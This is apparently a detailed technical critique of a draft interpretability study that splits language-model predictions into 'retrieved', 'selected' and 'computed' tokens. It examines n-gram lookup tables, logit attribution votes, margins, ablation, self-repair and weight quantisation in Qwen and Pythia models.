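*In-Context Language Learning* reports a similar pattern on artificial languages. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to 2-gram counts than to 3-gram counts (distances of 0.20 and 0.25), while a 12-layer model's were closer to 3-gram counts. If the larger model were compared only with a 2-gram table, it would seem to do something new, although a table of slightly longer runs describes it well.

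There is also some evidence of verbatim memorisation. Liu and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of a document, had them continue it by always choosing the top token, and checked the continuations against the Pile. Agreement with the table rose with model size, which they attribute to larger models memorising more of their training data and copying it more readily. Agreement was also higher for the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were trained on the Pile, than for the Llama-2 models, whose training data is not public. However, each model was continuing its own text, so a single memorised phrase could produce a long run of matches. Scott instead tests one prediction at a time on existing passages.

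Scott's explanation may still be right, but longer rules, memorised passages and new computation would all raise the computed share when it is measured against a fixed table of short rules. The rise therefore shows only that larger models more often predict tokens outside this table. Showing that they compute more would require other evidence.

### Program code

On code, the candidate set covers about 63% of the Qwen models' top tokens, compared with 85% on ordinary text. With 300 or more contexts, that gap is much too large to be due to chance. Scott's explanation is that "code is computed, not retrieved".

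The table is another possible explanation. Scott seems to have used the same captured table for both kinds of text, and he doesn't say what text it came from. If that text was mostly prose, the table's rules would have few useful entries for code. Coverage of 63% is also only 8 points above the 55% estimate for a fixed list of common tokens, as one might expect if the table helps little beyond its common tokens. This comparison is very rough, because brackets, line breaks and indentation are far more common in code than in prose.

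Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the table's source matters. They combined Llama-2's predictions with those of their table and measured the improvement on particular kinds of text. A table built only from the matching part of the Pile, such as medical grant abstracts when predicting other such abstracts, helped about as much as one built from the whole collection, and text of other kinds contributed almost nothing. They tested how well human text was predicted, not agreement with a model, but a mismatch between the table and the text would probably matter for both.

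Code is also often repeated. When Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with the Pile's test sets, they discarded 5.3% of the files from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but 0.3% of Wikipedia articles and 0.1% of the books from Project Gutenberg. GitHub files made up less than a tenth of the collection but about three quarters of what they discarded. Whole copied files are an extreme case, and much of the overlap may be boilerplate, but this much overlap is hard to reconcile with a general claim that code is not retrievable.

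But code also has features that short rules handle badly. Programmers invent variable names and use them again many lines later, and whether to close one bracket or two depends on how many are still open. An experiment could separate the explanations by building one table from code and another from the same amount of prose, then using each on both kinds of text. If coverage of code rose to around 85% with the code table, the original gap would be due to a mismatch between the table and the text. If it stayed near 63%, Scott's explanation would look much stronger.

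### Lookup as a way to speed up generation

Some programs that run language models test simple lookup against a model's predictions because it saves time. In prompt lookup, the program drafts several tokens with an induction rule, copying them from earlier in the text. Other methods draft from n-gram counts or a large text collection. The model then checks all the drafted tokens in one pass, which often takes little longer than producing a single token. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the model's choice, so the final text is the same as it would be without the draft.

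If the model always takes its top token, the acceptance rate is a kind of retrieved share for a rule chosen in advance. It is stricter than Scott's retrieved share because it excludes selected tokens and matches with any other rule. Suppose each drafted token had an independent 57% chance of matching, which is the longest-match rule's match rate on TinyStories. A draft of four tokens would then save 0.57 + 0.57² + 0.57³ + 0.57⁴, or about 1.2 tokens per pass on average.

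Acceptance rates are still a poor substitute for a measured share. A program may draft only when it finds a match, so the rate leaves out contexts where lookup finds nothing. The program also checks only the part of the draft before the first error. A high rate may also reflect the task more than the model, because a model repeats most of a document when editing it but has much less to copy when writing a new story.

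### Controls for a better measurement

The easiest improvement would be to replace the Zipf estimate with a direct count of how often the model's top token is among the 540 most common tokens. A slightly better baseline would give each prediction the candidate set of a different, randomly chosen context. This keeps the size of the sets and their mixture of common and rare tokens but breaks the link with the context. If coverage fell from 85% to 60%, the context would account for 25 percentage points of the original coverage. Neither check requires running the model again.

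A second improvement would be to report the shares for many table sizes instead of one, varying both the number of tokens that each rule proposes and the length of the runs it uses. As the table grows, the computed share might fall quickly and then level off at, say, 8%, which would give some support to the word "irreducible", or it might keep falling with every enlargement. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of adding their table to a model grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the table's size, from about 1.4 billion to 360 billion tokens. They used a different measure, but their result gives no reason to expect the computed share to level off early.

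The table should also come from the model's own training data where possible. This could be done for Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, but not for Qwen2.5, because Alibaba has not published its training data. Someone would first have to index the Pile using Pythia's tokenizer. Liu and colleagues report that looking up a full set of continuations takes about 88 milliseconds, so 500 contexts would take less than a minute. The candidate set would need to include continuations of shorter matches, because the longest match often has only one continuation.

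Such an index would also show whether the test passages are in the training data. The Pile contains large collections of books, and Scott tested Pythia on book prose. If the models saw the test passages in training, some tokens classed as computed may come from memorised lines. If the passages are new to the models and the computed share still rises with model size when the table has long entries, memorisation would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

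## What differs inside the model: votes, margins and agreement between components

Comparing top tokens with a table doesn't show whether the network produces retrieved, selected and computed tokens in different ways. To find out, Scott splits each prediction into contributions from the model's components, then compares the classes by how many components contribute to the winning token's logit, how close the prediction is to changing, and how many components would favour the winning token on their own.

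### From component outputs to votes

The splitting method is direct logit attribution, which Scott takes from Elhage and colleagues. It works because the final residual vector *r* is a sum. If the components output the vectors *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, then the logit of a token *v* with output vector *U*ᵥ is

*L*ᵥ = *r* · *U*ᵥ = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) · *U*ᵥ = *d*₁ · *U*ᵥ + *d*₂ · *U*ᵥ + … + *d*ₙ · *U*ᵥ

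Each term on the right is one component's vote for the token. A negative vote lowers the token's logit. The models in this study add no constant to their logits, so the votes for a token sum to its logit.

*Projective Incidence Calculus* says that no nonlinearity lies between the components and this final comparison. That leaves out the last normalisation step in Qwen2.5 and Pythia, so the votes add up only if the calculation holds that step's scaling factor fixed. Scott reports that the votes of the 49 blocks in Qwen2.5-0.5B add up to the winning logit with an average error below 0.00001. The sum is an algebraic identity that would also hold for an untrained network, so this result shows only that the program does the arithmetic correctly.

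### The three measures on a small example

The toy model from the introduction has an attention head with output (0.5, 1) and an MLP block with output (1.5, 0). Its output vectors are (1.5, 1) for "time", (1, 0.5) for "midnight" and (−1, 0) for "bicycle". These give the following votes:

| | time | midnight | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| MLP block | 2.25 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
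| Sum (logit) | 4 | 2.5 | −2 |

The participation ratio uses only the votes for the winning token, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

participation ratio = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)² ÷ (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*ₙ²)

If *k* components contribute equal votes and the rest contribute none, the ratio is *k*, so it is 1 when one component supplies the whole logit. In the toy model it is 4² ÷ (1.75² + 2.25²), or about 1.97, which is close to 2 because the two votes are nearly equal.

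The margin is the winning logit minus the runner-up's, here 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The normalised margin divides this by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors:

normalised margin = (*L*ₜ − *L*ᵤ) ÷ |*U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ|

Here *t* is the winner and *u* the runner-up. The vectors for "time" and "midnight" differ by (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the normalised margin is about 2.12.

The normalised margin is the distance from *r* to the boundary where the two tokens tie. This boundary is the flat surface in the space of residual vectors where *r* · (*U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ) = 0. Moving *r* a distance *s* straight towards it lowers the margin by *s* × |*U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ|, so the margin reaches zero when *s* equals the normalised margin.

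A token with a lower logit than the runner-up can have a nearer boundary, so the draft is not always right to call this the distance to the nearest boundary. Suppose the toy model had a fourth token, "again", with output vector (−0.5, 1.5). Its logit would be 0.5, far below that of "midnight", but its boundary with "time" would be 1.70 away instead of 2.12. Scott avoids this problem in the distances he reports by searching all 151,936 tokens for the nearest boundary.

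Readout multiplicity is the number of components whose votes rank the winning token first. The head and the MLP block both give "time" their highest vote, so its readout multiplicity is 2. In real models, the count covers only the 12 components with the largest votes for the winning token.

A token can also win with a multiplicity of zero. *Projective Incidence Calculus* gives this example with two components and three tokens:

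| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum (logit) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Component 1 alone would produce B and component 2 alone would produce C, but their sum produces A. Scott calls such a token emergent.

If both components had voted (2, 1.5, 1.5) instead, the logits, the margin and the participation ratio of 2 would be the same, but the multiplicity would be 2. Multiplicity describes how the components produced a total. It doesn't itself affect the model's output, which depends only on the totals.

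### What Scott measured

On the two Qwen models, the participation ratio is between 42 and 49 for retrieved, selected and computed tokens alike. This counts against a possibility Scott had considered, that one dominant component determines each retrieved token while many components contribute to each computed one.

A ratio of 45 does not show that the logit is a "uniformly distributed" sum, which he also claims. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers with 14 attention heads each. The heads, MLP blocks and embedding make 361 components, and if their votes were all equal, the ratio would be 361. A ratio of 45 would mean that the standard deviation of the votes is more than two and a half times their average. If the votes followed a bell curve, about 35% of them would be negative. Counting each MLP neuron separately would put the ratio even further from its maximum.

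The participation ratio also depends on the model's shape. On the four Pythia models, from smallest to largest, it is 13, 27, 63 and 35, and these models have 48, 144, 384 and 128 attention heads respectively. Scott therefore treats 45 as specific to the Qwen models, not as a constant. But *Projective Incidence Calculus* later contradicts the measurement by saying that retrievable predictions have a low participation ratio and computed ones a high ratio, and it uses this claim to argue for compressing the two differently.

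The margins do differ between the classes. The average distances to the nearest boundary are:

| Model | Retrieved | Selected | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding version | 2.23 | 1.34 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general version | 2.78 | 1.45 | 1.22 |

Retrieved tokens are clearly further from a boundary than selected or computed tokens, and the same gap appears on all four Pythia models. The difference between selected and computed tokens is less certain. Scott says it is within noise on the general Qwen model, and it reverses on Pythia-160M, where he had only 13 computed tokens.

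A large margin mostly means that the model is confident, and a model is expected to be more confident about tokens that short phrases make likely. The margin would also be large for a prediction that took a lot of computation but had only one sensible answer, such as the closing bracket in a line of code. The margins are therefore consistent with retrieved tokens being easier to predict, but they don't show that the model looks them up.

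In the coding model, multiplicity is zero for 84% of computed tokens and averages 1.45 for selected tokens. In the general model, the corresponding figures are 76% and 1.06. The correlation between multiplicity and margin is about 0.15, so either one explains about 2% of the variation in the other.

To check whether confidence explained this difference, Scott compared tokens with similar margins. In the coding model, the figures are 65% and 71% for tokens in the candidate set and 17% and 16% for computed tokens. He does not define these percentages, but they appear to be the share of tokens with a multiplicity of at least one in each of two margin ranges. With 300 to 500 contexts, each model has only about 45 to 75 computed tokens to divide between the ranges, but a gap of around 50 percentage points is too large to be noise.

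The comparison does not control for how common the tokens are. The candidate set probably contains mostly common tokens, and some components may raise the scores of common tokens in every context. The token "the" would then have a higher multiplicity than "jetty" for reasons unrelated to the passage. Comparing computed tokens with equally common tokens from the candidate set would test whether frequency explains the difference.

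For only 14% of computed tokens in the coding model and 8% in the general one, the nearest boundary was the one between the computed token and the token the table would have given. That boundary should be the nearest when the computed token only just beat the table's token, so Scott concludes that computed predictions depart from the rules more substantially. The near misses were mostly choices between "a" and "the", "will" and "is", a semicolon and a comma, or the endings "-ful" and "-y".

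This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. There are only about 10 to 16 near misses across both models, which is very few for describing what kind of token they are. A table's choice could also be the second or third nearest competitor out of more than 150,000 tokens, which would still be quite close. The nearest competitor by distance also need not be the model's second choice, as the example of "again" in the toy model shows. A count of how often the table's choice had the second-highest logit would be easier to interpret.

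### Different votes for the same predictions

Votes have a more basic problem, which is that two models can give identical predictions with very different votes. Suppose someone adds the same vector *a* to every token's output vector. Each logit becomes

*r* · (*U*ᵥ + *a*) = *L*ᵥ + *r* · *a*

The extra term is the same for every token, so it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, *e* to the power *r* · *a*, and cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but component *i*'s vote changes from *d*ᵢ · *U*ᵥ to *d*ᵢ · *U*ᵥ + *d*ᵢ · *a*.

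In the toy model, adding (0, −1.75) to all three output vectors lowers the head's vote for "time" from 1.75 to 0 and leaves the MLP block's vote at 2.25. The logits become 2.25, 0.75 and −3.75, which give the same probabilities as before. The participation ratio drops from 1.97, which suggests that both components contribute about equally, to exactly 1, which suggests that only the MLP block contributes.

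The difference between a component's votes for two tokens does not change, because *a* cancels:

*d*ᵢ · (*U*ₜ + *a*) − *d*ᵢ · (*U*ᵤ + *a*) = *d*ᵢ · (*U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ)

The head's votes are 1.75 for "time" and 1 for "midnight" before the change, and 0 and −0.75 after it, so the difference is 0.75 both times. The MLP block's difference is also 0.75, and adding it to the head's gives the margin of 1.5.

Vote differences also cancel the support a component gives equally to the winner and the runner-up. In an example from *Projective Incidence Calculus*, a component casts a vote of 3 for the winner. If the winner's and runner-up's output vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the component also casts a vote of 2.85 for the runner-up, so it adds only 0.15 to the margin.

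Real models have a large common vector of this kind. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the output vectors of Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. By the end of training, the average output vector in each model pointed almost exactly along the strongest single direction in the set. The study subtracted this average before further analysis because including it made the vectors look more alike.

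The participation ratio may be the same for every class because all output vectors have a large part in common. A component's vote for any token would then consist mostly of its vote for the common part, and the ratio would be about the same whichever token the model predicted and however it did so. Nobody has shown that this happens in the Qwen models, but the possibility makes the constant ratio weak evidence that retrieved and computed tokens have the same mechanism.

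Subtracting the average output vector from each output vector would be an easy test. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each vote would then be measured relative to the component's average vote over the whole vocabulary. A participation ratio calculated from the differences between votes for the top two tokens would describe only the choice between those tokens. Scott calculates these differences for his ablation experiments but does not report such a ratio.

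### Distances depend on the coordinates

Adding the same vector to every output vector doesn't change the normalised margin, since *U*ₜ − *U*ᵤ stays the same. But the normalised margin does change if we multiply the first number of every output vector in the toy model by 10 and divide the first number of the residual vector by 10. The residual vector becomes (0.2, 1) and the output vector for "time" becomes (15, 1), which still gives a logit of 0.2 × 15 + 1 × 1 = 4. Every other logit and every vote also stays the same.

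The distances are much smaller, however. The boundary with "midnight" was 2.12 away and is now 0.30 away. The boundary with "bicycle" was 2.23 away and is now 0.24 away, so "bicycle" has replaced "midnight" as the nearest competitor.

The same works for any invertible matrix applied to the output vectors, as long as the inverse of its transpose is applied to the residual vector. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, if two models of this kind give identical logits for all inputs, such a change relates their final vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines this change with the shift by a common vector and notes that the probabilities stay the same under both. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that ordinary angles and distances are not a natural geometry for these vectors.

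Each kind of change therefore affects a different measure:

| Measure | Same vector added to every output vector | Matrix change of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | same | same |
| Normalised margin, nearest competitor | same | can change |
| Votes, participation ratio | can change | same |
| Vote differences | same | same |
| Multiplicity, all components | same | same |
| Multiplicity, top 12 components | can change | same |

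Multiplicity is the measure least affected by a shift. A shift adds the same amount to all of a component's votes, so the token with its largest vote stays the same. The shift can still change which 12 components have the largest votes for the winning token.

Scott could reply that he compares the classes within one model, where all tokens have the same coordinates. The final normalisation also works in those coordinates, so they are less arbitrary than they look from the algebra. The gap between retrieved tokens and the rest would probably also appear in the plain margin, because it mostly reflects confidence. The near-miss percentages are more doubtful, because they depend on which boundary is nearest.

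### Votes that cancel

The participation ratio is easiest to interpret when all votes are positive. Suppose the toy model had two more components, with votes of 3 and −3 for "time". The logit would still be 4, but the ratio would drop to 16 ÷ 26.125, or about 0.6. With four components contributing, a ratio below one can't be read as a count of them.

Large opposite votes do occur. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) examines a head in the first layer of a small four-layer transformer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 91% of that head's output from the residual stream by writing roughly its opposite. This may free up space for later layers.

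They then measured these heads' votes on the difference between the model's top two tokens. The first head's votes had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the heads that erase its output. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head seemed to contribute.

A further test showed that a head can vote for a token regardless of the prompt. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head votes strongly for "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its vote hardly changed. A head like this could add to a token's multiplicity without using the context.

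The study covers one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues say further work is needed to establish how general the effect is. They recommend testing each component on varied prompts and changing its output to see what happens.

Votes can also miss components that matter. A head may pass on information that a later MLP block turns into support for the right token, and the vote is then credited to the block. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks this as the most serious error in direct votes for heads in early layers, ahead of the error that arises when later heads amplify or cancel their output. A small vote is therefore poor evidence that a component played no part, especially if the component is in an early layer.

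### Where one component ends and the next begins

Both the participation ratio and multiplicity depend on what counts as one component. Treating the components that vote (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3) as one component gives a combined vote of (4, 3, 3). The multiplicity of A rises from 0 to 1, although nothing in the network has changed. If the whole network counted as one component, every token would have a multiplicity of 1.

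The number of components that effectively support a prediction also depends on how the network is divided. Scott finds about 8 to 10 when the components are the 49 attention and MLP blocks, and about 45 when he divides the network more finely. An attention head is a reasonable unit because each head has its own attention weights, but a single learned fact or tendency could involve several heads or a small part of one.

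The figures of 84% and 76% are upper bounds because the count covers only the 12 strongest components. A token can have a multiplicity of zero even if the 13th strongest component, or any of dozens of weaker ones, would produce it alone. Raising the limit from 12 to 50 would show whether most computed tokens still lack any such component.

### A second definition of "retrieved"

Scott's definition without the table uses multiplicity. A token is retrieved if its multiplicity is at least one and computed if it is zero. In principle, this might be a better definition because it concerns the inside of the model. But it often disagrees with the table-based definition, and the draft uses the same names for both.

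The disagreement is greatest for the smallest Pythia models. Multiplicity is close to zero for every class on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, so by the second definition these models retrieve almost nothing, yet about 36% of their top tokens are the first choice of a rule in the table. The limit of 12 components seems unlikely to explain this, since 12 is a quarter of the heads in the 70M model and a much smaller fraction in the larger ones.

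These small models do store associations, including the bigram predictions that Chang and Bergen recovered from them. The associations are probably spread over several components, none of which would pick the right token alone. If so, a multiplicity of zero does not mean the model computed the token in any deeper sense.

The trend with size also depends on the definition. Under the table definition, the computed share rises as the Pythia models grow. Scott reports that multiplicity rises between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and is stable after that, so under the second definition the computed share would start near 100% and fall with size.

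On the coding version of Qwen, about a third of the tokens in the candidate set seem to have a multiplicity of zero, based on the confidence-matched figures. Counting these as computed, along with the 84% of table-computed tokens that have no supporting component, raises the computed share from 15% to about 40%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the share depends heavily on the definition. Giving the two classifications different names would avoid most of the confusion. A table of how many predictions fall into each combination of the two classifications would be more informative than either share alone.

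### What the formal theory adds

Scott builds a theory on these votes and presents it in three forms. The first extends incidence calculus, Alan Bundy's 1985 method for reasoning about probability. Bundy represents a statement by the set of situations in which it is true, so the overlap between two sets gives the probability that both statements hold. Scott's version replaces the sets with output vectors and the overlap with the inner product of those vectors.

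The second form uses tropical geometry, in which taking the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Choosing the top token becomes a polynomial calculation, and flat boundaries divide the space of residual vectors into regions, one for each winning token. The third form is a program in Datalog, a rule-based database language, with weights attached to its facts. One rule for combining the tokens' totals gives the softmax probabilities, and another, taking the maximum, gives the top token.

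Most of the theorems follow quickly from the fact that the votes sum to the logit. For example, multiplying *e* to the power of each vote gives *e* to the power of the logit, which is what softmax uses. Another theorem is that no small group of components accounts for an effect spread evenly over many, but it assumes the even spread from the start.

The theory also divides computed tokens into reducible and irreducible ones. A token is reducible if some smaller group of components would produce it, and irreducible if only the full set does. In the example with votes (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), A is irreducible. With a third component that votes (0, 0.5, 0), A still wins and still has a multiplicity of zero, but it is reducible because the first two components are enough to produce it.

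Scott proves with small examples that both kinds exist, but does not count them in a real model. In a network with hundreds of components, an irreducible token would no longer be the top prediction if any one component, even the weakest, were left out of the sum. Such tokens are probably rare, so "irreducible computation" is a misleading name for the whole computed class.

Two larger claims are conjectures. One is that the gap between the model's tropical rank, a measure of complexity, and that of the best lookup table sets a minimum amount of irreducible computation. The other is that tracing a prediction faithfully to its sources requires vectors instead of single numbers.

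Even the proven parts cannot distinguish lookup from computation. *Projective Incidence Calculus* states that the basic identities hold for any model that adds up vectors, compares the sum with one output vector per token and applies softmax. Such a model could consist entirely of tables. For example, one table might store the scores (2, 3, 0) for the previous word and another the scores (2, 0, 3) for the word before that. The model would look up both rows, add them and output A with a multiplicity of zero.

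## Testing the split by removing parts of the model

Votes measure what each component adds to a prediction, but not whether the prediction depends on that component. Ablation tests this dependence more directly, by removing a component's output, running the rest of the model and checking whether the top token changes. If retrieved and computed tokens came from different mechanisms, removing the same component might affect them differently.

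### Ways to take a component out

When a component is removed, something has to replace its output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it also removes whatever the component adds to every text. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 after a true statement and 3 after a false one. Changing it from 5 to 4, halfway between the two, removes its information about whether the statement is true, and changing it to 3 makes it signal a false statement. Changing it to 0 moves it five times as far as changing it to 4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on a single scale of this kind and point out that the data, not the experimenter, determines how far each one moves a component.

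Resample ablation keeps the output realistic, but the result depends on the replacement text, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts. Scott uses zero ablation, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests avoiding because it changes the length of the residual vector the most.

Removing a component can affect the output in two ways. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, which is roughly the loss of the removed component's own contribution. The indirect effect passes through later components, whose inputs have changed. Ablation measures the total effect, since all later components recompute their outputs after the removal.

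### When a removal should change the top token

If removing a component had only direct effects, we could use the margin Δ to predict when the removal changes the top token. Let *D*ⱼ be component *j*'s contribution to the margin, meaning the amount it adds to the winner's score minus the amount it adds to the runner-up's. Removing component *j* leaves a margin of Δ − *D*ⱼ, so the runner-up overtakes the winner if *D*ⱼ is greater than Δ.

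In the toy model, the attention head and the MLP block each contribute 0.75 to a margin of 1.5. Removing the head leaves 0.75, and "time" still wins. Now add a third component with output (−1, −1):

| | Vote for "time" | Vote for "midnight" | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MLP block | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Third component | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

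The margin is now 0.5. Removing the head lowers it to −0.25, so the model predicts "midnight". The head contributes as much as before, so the prediction changes because the margin was smaller to begin with.

Even without indirect effects, a third token can overtake both the winner and the runner-up when *D*ⱼ is smaller than the margin, so this rule is not quite an identity, though Scott calls it one.

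### What happens when the top component goes

For each prediction, Scott zeroed the component with the largest vote for the winning token. The table shows how often the top token changed, in per cent:

| Model | Retrieved | Selected | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding version | 22 | 40 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general version | 26 | 48 | 61 |

Computed tokens flip about 2.4 times as often as retrieved ones. The draft's example command for this test uses 300 contexts, which would include about 45 computed tokens per model. With samples of that size, the gap between retrieved and selected tokens is too large to be noise. The gap between selected and computed tokens is less certain, at 13 or 14 points with a margin of error of about 16.

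Removing the component with the largest *D*ⱼ would be a cleaner test, because the component with the largest vote may support the runner-up almost as strongly.

### Close decisions flip more easily

Computed tokens have the smallest margins on average, so we would expect them to flip more often whatever produced them. Scott checked the effect of margin by dividing predictions into thirds. These are the flip rates in per cent, separated by readout multiplicity, the number of strong components that would pick the token alone:

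| Readout multiplicity | Smallest margins | Middle third | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 27 | 7 |
| 2 or more | 76 | 41 | 17 |

The flip rate drops steeply as the margin grows. Surprisingly, tokens that several components support flip slightly more often than tokens that no component supports on its own. This may be because the removed component supports the token only in the first case.

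Scott therefore made a fairer comparison, using only cases where the removed component would pick the token on its own. Support from a second component doesn't reliably keep the prediction from changing. With small margins, the predicted token changed 90% of the time if no other component supported it and 80% if one did. With large margins, the rates were 4% and 21%.

He also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a flip from several variables at once. With the variables on a common scale, the margin had weights of −4.21 and −3.11 in the two models, and the removed component's contribution to the margin had weights of 2.82 and 1.16. A multiplicity of two or more had weights of only −0.60 and 0.06. Leaving multiplicity out increased the regression's average error (log-loss) by 0.0035 in one model and did not measurably increase it in the other.

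In the coding model, the share of flips also fell, from 53% to 18%, as the output vectors of the winner and runner-up became more alike. The average size of *D*ⱼ fell from 1.47 to 0.86, which Scott attributes to components raising both tokens' scores at once. This can't be the whole explanation, because the margin depends on the same difference between output vectors, so flips become rarer only if the contributions shrink faster than the margins.

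The higher flip rate of computed tokens is therefore mostly what we would expect from their small margins, and isn't evidence that a separate mechanism produces them. A model that used only tables would also make predictions that flip easily wherever two entries had nearly equal scores.

However, the draft doesn't compare retrieved and computed tokens with equal margins. It matches margins between levels of multiplicity, and multiplicity is only loosely related to the classes. If the rates for a multiplicity of zero applied to the coding model's computed tokens, a 54% flip rate would require between two thirds and three quarters of those tokens to have margins in the smallest third. Scott doesn't report how many do. Adding the class to the regression would show whether the class predicts anything beyond what the margin predicts.

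### Why many expected flips don't happen

In the coding model, only 3 of 300 predictions flipped when the linear rule predicted no flip, compared with 17 of 300 in the general model. But when the rule predicted a flip, the original token remained the top prediction about half the time, because later layers changed their outputs.

The rule is thus less accurate than the small number of missed flips suggests. A rule that always predicted a flip would miss none. About 38% of the coding model's tokens flipped, so if half of the predicted flips did not happen, the rule must have predicted a flip for roughly three quarters of all tokens and been wrong about more than a third of all tokens.

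Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it as the change in a token's logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the top token. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered that token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the self-repair.

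Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads from several models on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. They estimate that the final normalisation step alone makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits.

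That part of the repair can't explain Scott's results. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, and his Qwen models add no constant to the logits afterwards. The outputs of later components must have changed in his experiment.

### Does repair have a location?

Scott describes the repair as diffuse, with no single place responsible. For 18–34% of the rescued predictions, the original token remained the top prediction whichever later block he also removed. Removing a single later head undid a rescue only about 4% of the time. This is close to one divided by the participation ratio (2.5–2.8%), as he would expect if many components contributed equally to the repair.

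The same figures are also consistent with more local repair. For the other 66–82% of rescues, at least one block was essential. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 attention heads, so a component halfway through the network has about 170 heads after it, and 4% of those is about seven. The average would be the same whether removing each later head had a small chance of undoing a rescue or removing any of seven particular heads always did. Scott would also need to remove the same later heads with the original component intact, because some of those removals might flip the prediction anyway.

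On one well-studied task, repair can be traced to specific attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads that help GPT-2 small complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. The right name's average margin over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the outputs of those eight heads at their original values, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

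Their method looks for heads whose removal matters more once the main heads are gone. In twelve further tests on this and other tasks, its scores agreed only weakly with the repair each head carried out (average rank correlation 0.12). Repair may therefore be harder to locate elsewhere. The neurons that do the repair may also vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the repair, but in the model they checked, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. Averaging over many texts would make such repair look spread across many neurons even if only a few were responsible in each text.

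The formula can also record repair when no backup has switched on. In an example adapted from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula counts the difference of 0.7 as repair, although nothing has taken over the head's job.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that supplied just over half of the evidence for the verdict. They then varied the activations of these neurons in steps and measured how later parts of the network responded. Of the 81 directions they could test, 68 responded roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that turned on only when needed would stay flat and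 then rise. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main neurons even in the intact model.

Their evidence comes mainly from one task and from parts of the network whose output vectors raise or lower the scores of words about truth. If the explanation holds more widely, a component's direct contribution to a token's score often overstates how much the prediction depends on that component, and many of Scott's "rescued" tokens were never close to changing.

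Scott identifies this diffuse repair with "irreducible computation", but his measurements don't connect it to computed tokens. The rescue rate rises from 14% to 61% as the margin grows, and retrieved tokens have the largest margins, so later layers may well rescue retrieved tokens most often. Scott doesn't give the rate for each class.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, so most weights change slightly. Scott rounded one block at a time and counted how often the top token changed:

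| Model | Retrieved (%) | Computed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding version | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general version | 2.4 | 18.8 |

The example command for this test uses only 80 contexts, of which about 12 would be computed. The percentages match 1 flip in 17 computed tokens for the coding model and 3 in 16 for the general one, although Scott may have averaged over many blocks instead. If the 2.4% was 1 retrieved token in 42, a gap as large as the general model's would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the coding model's gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

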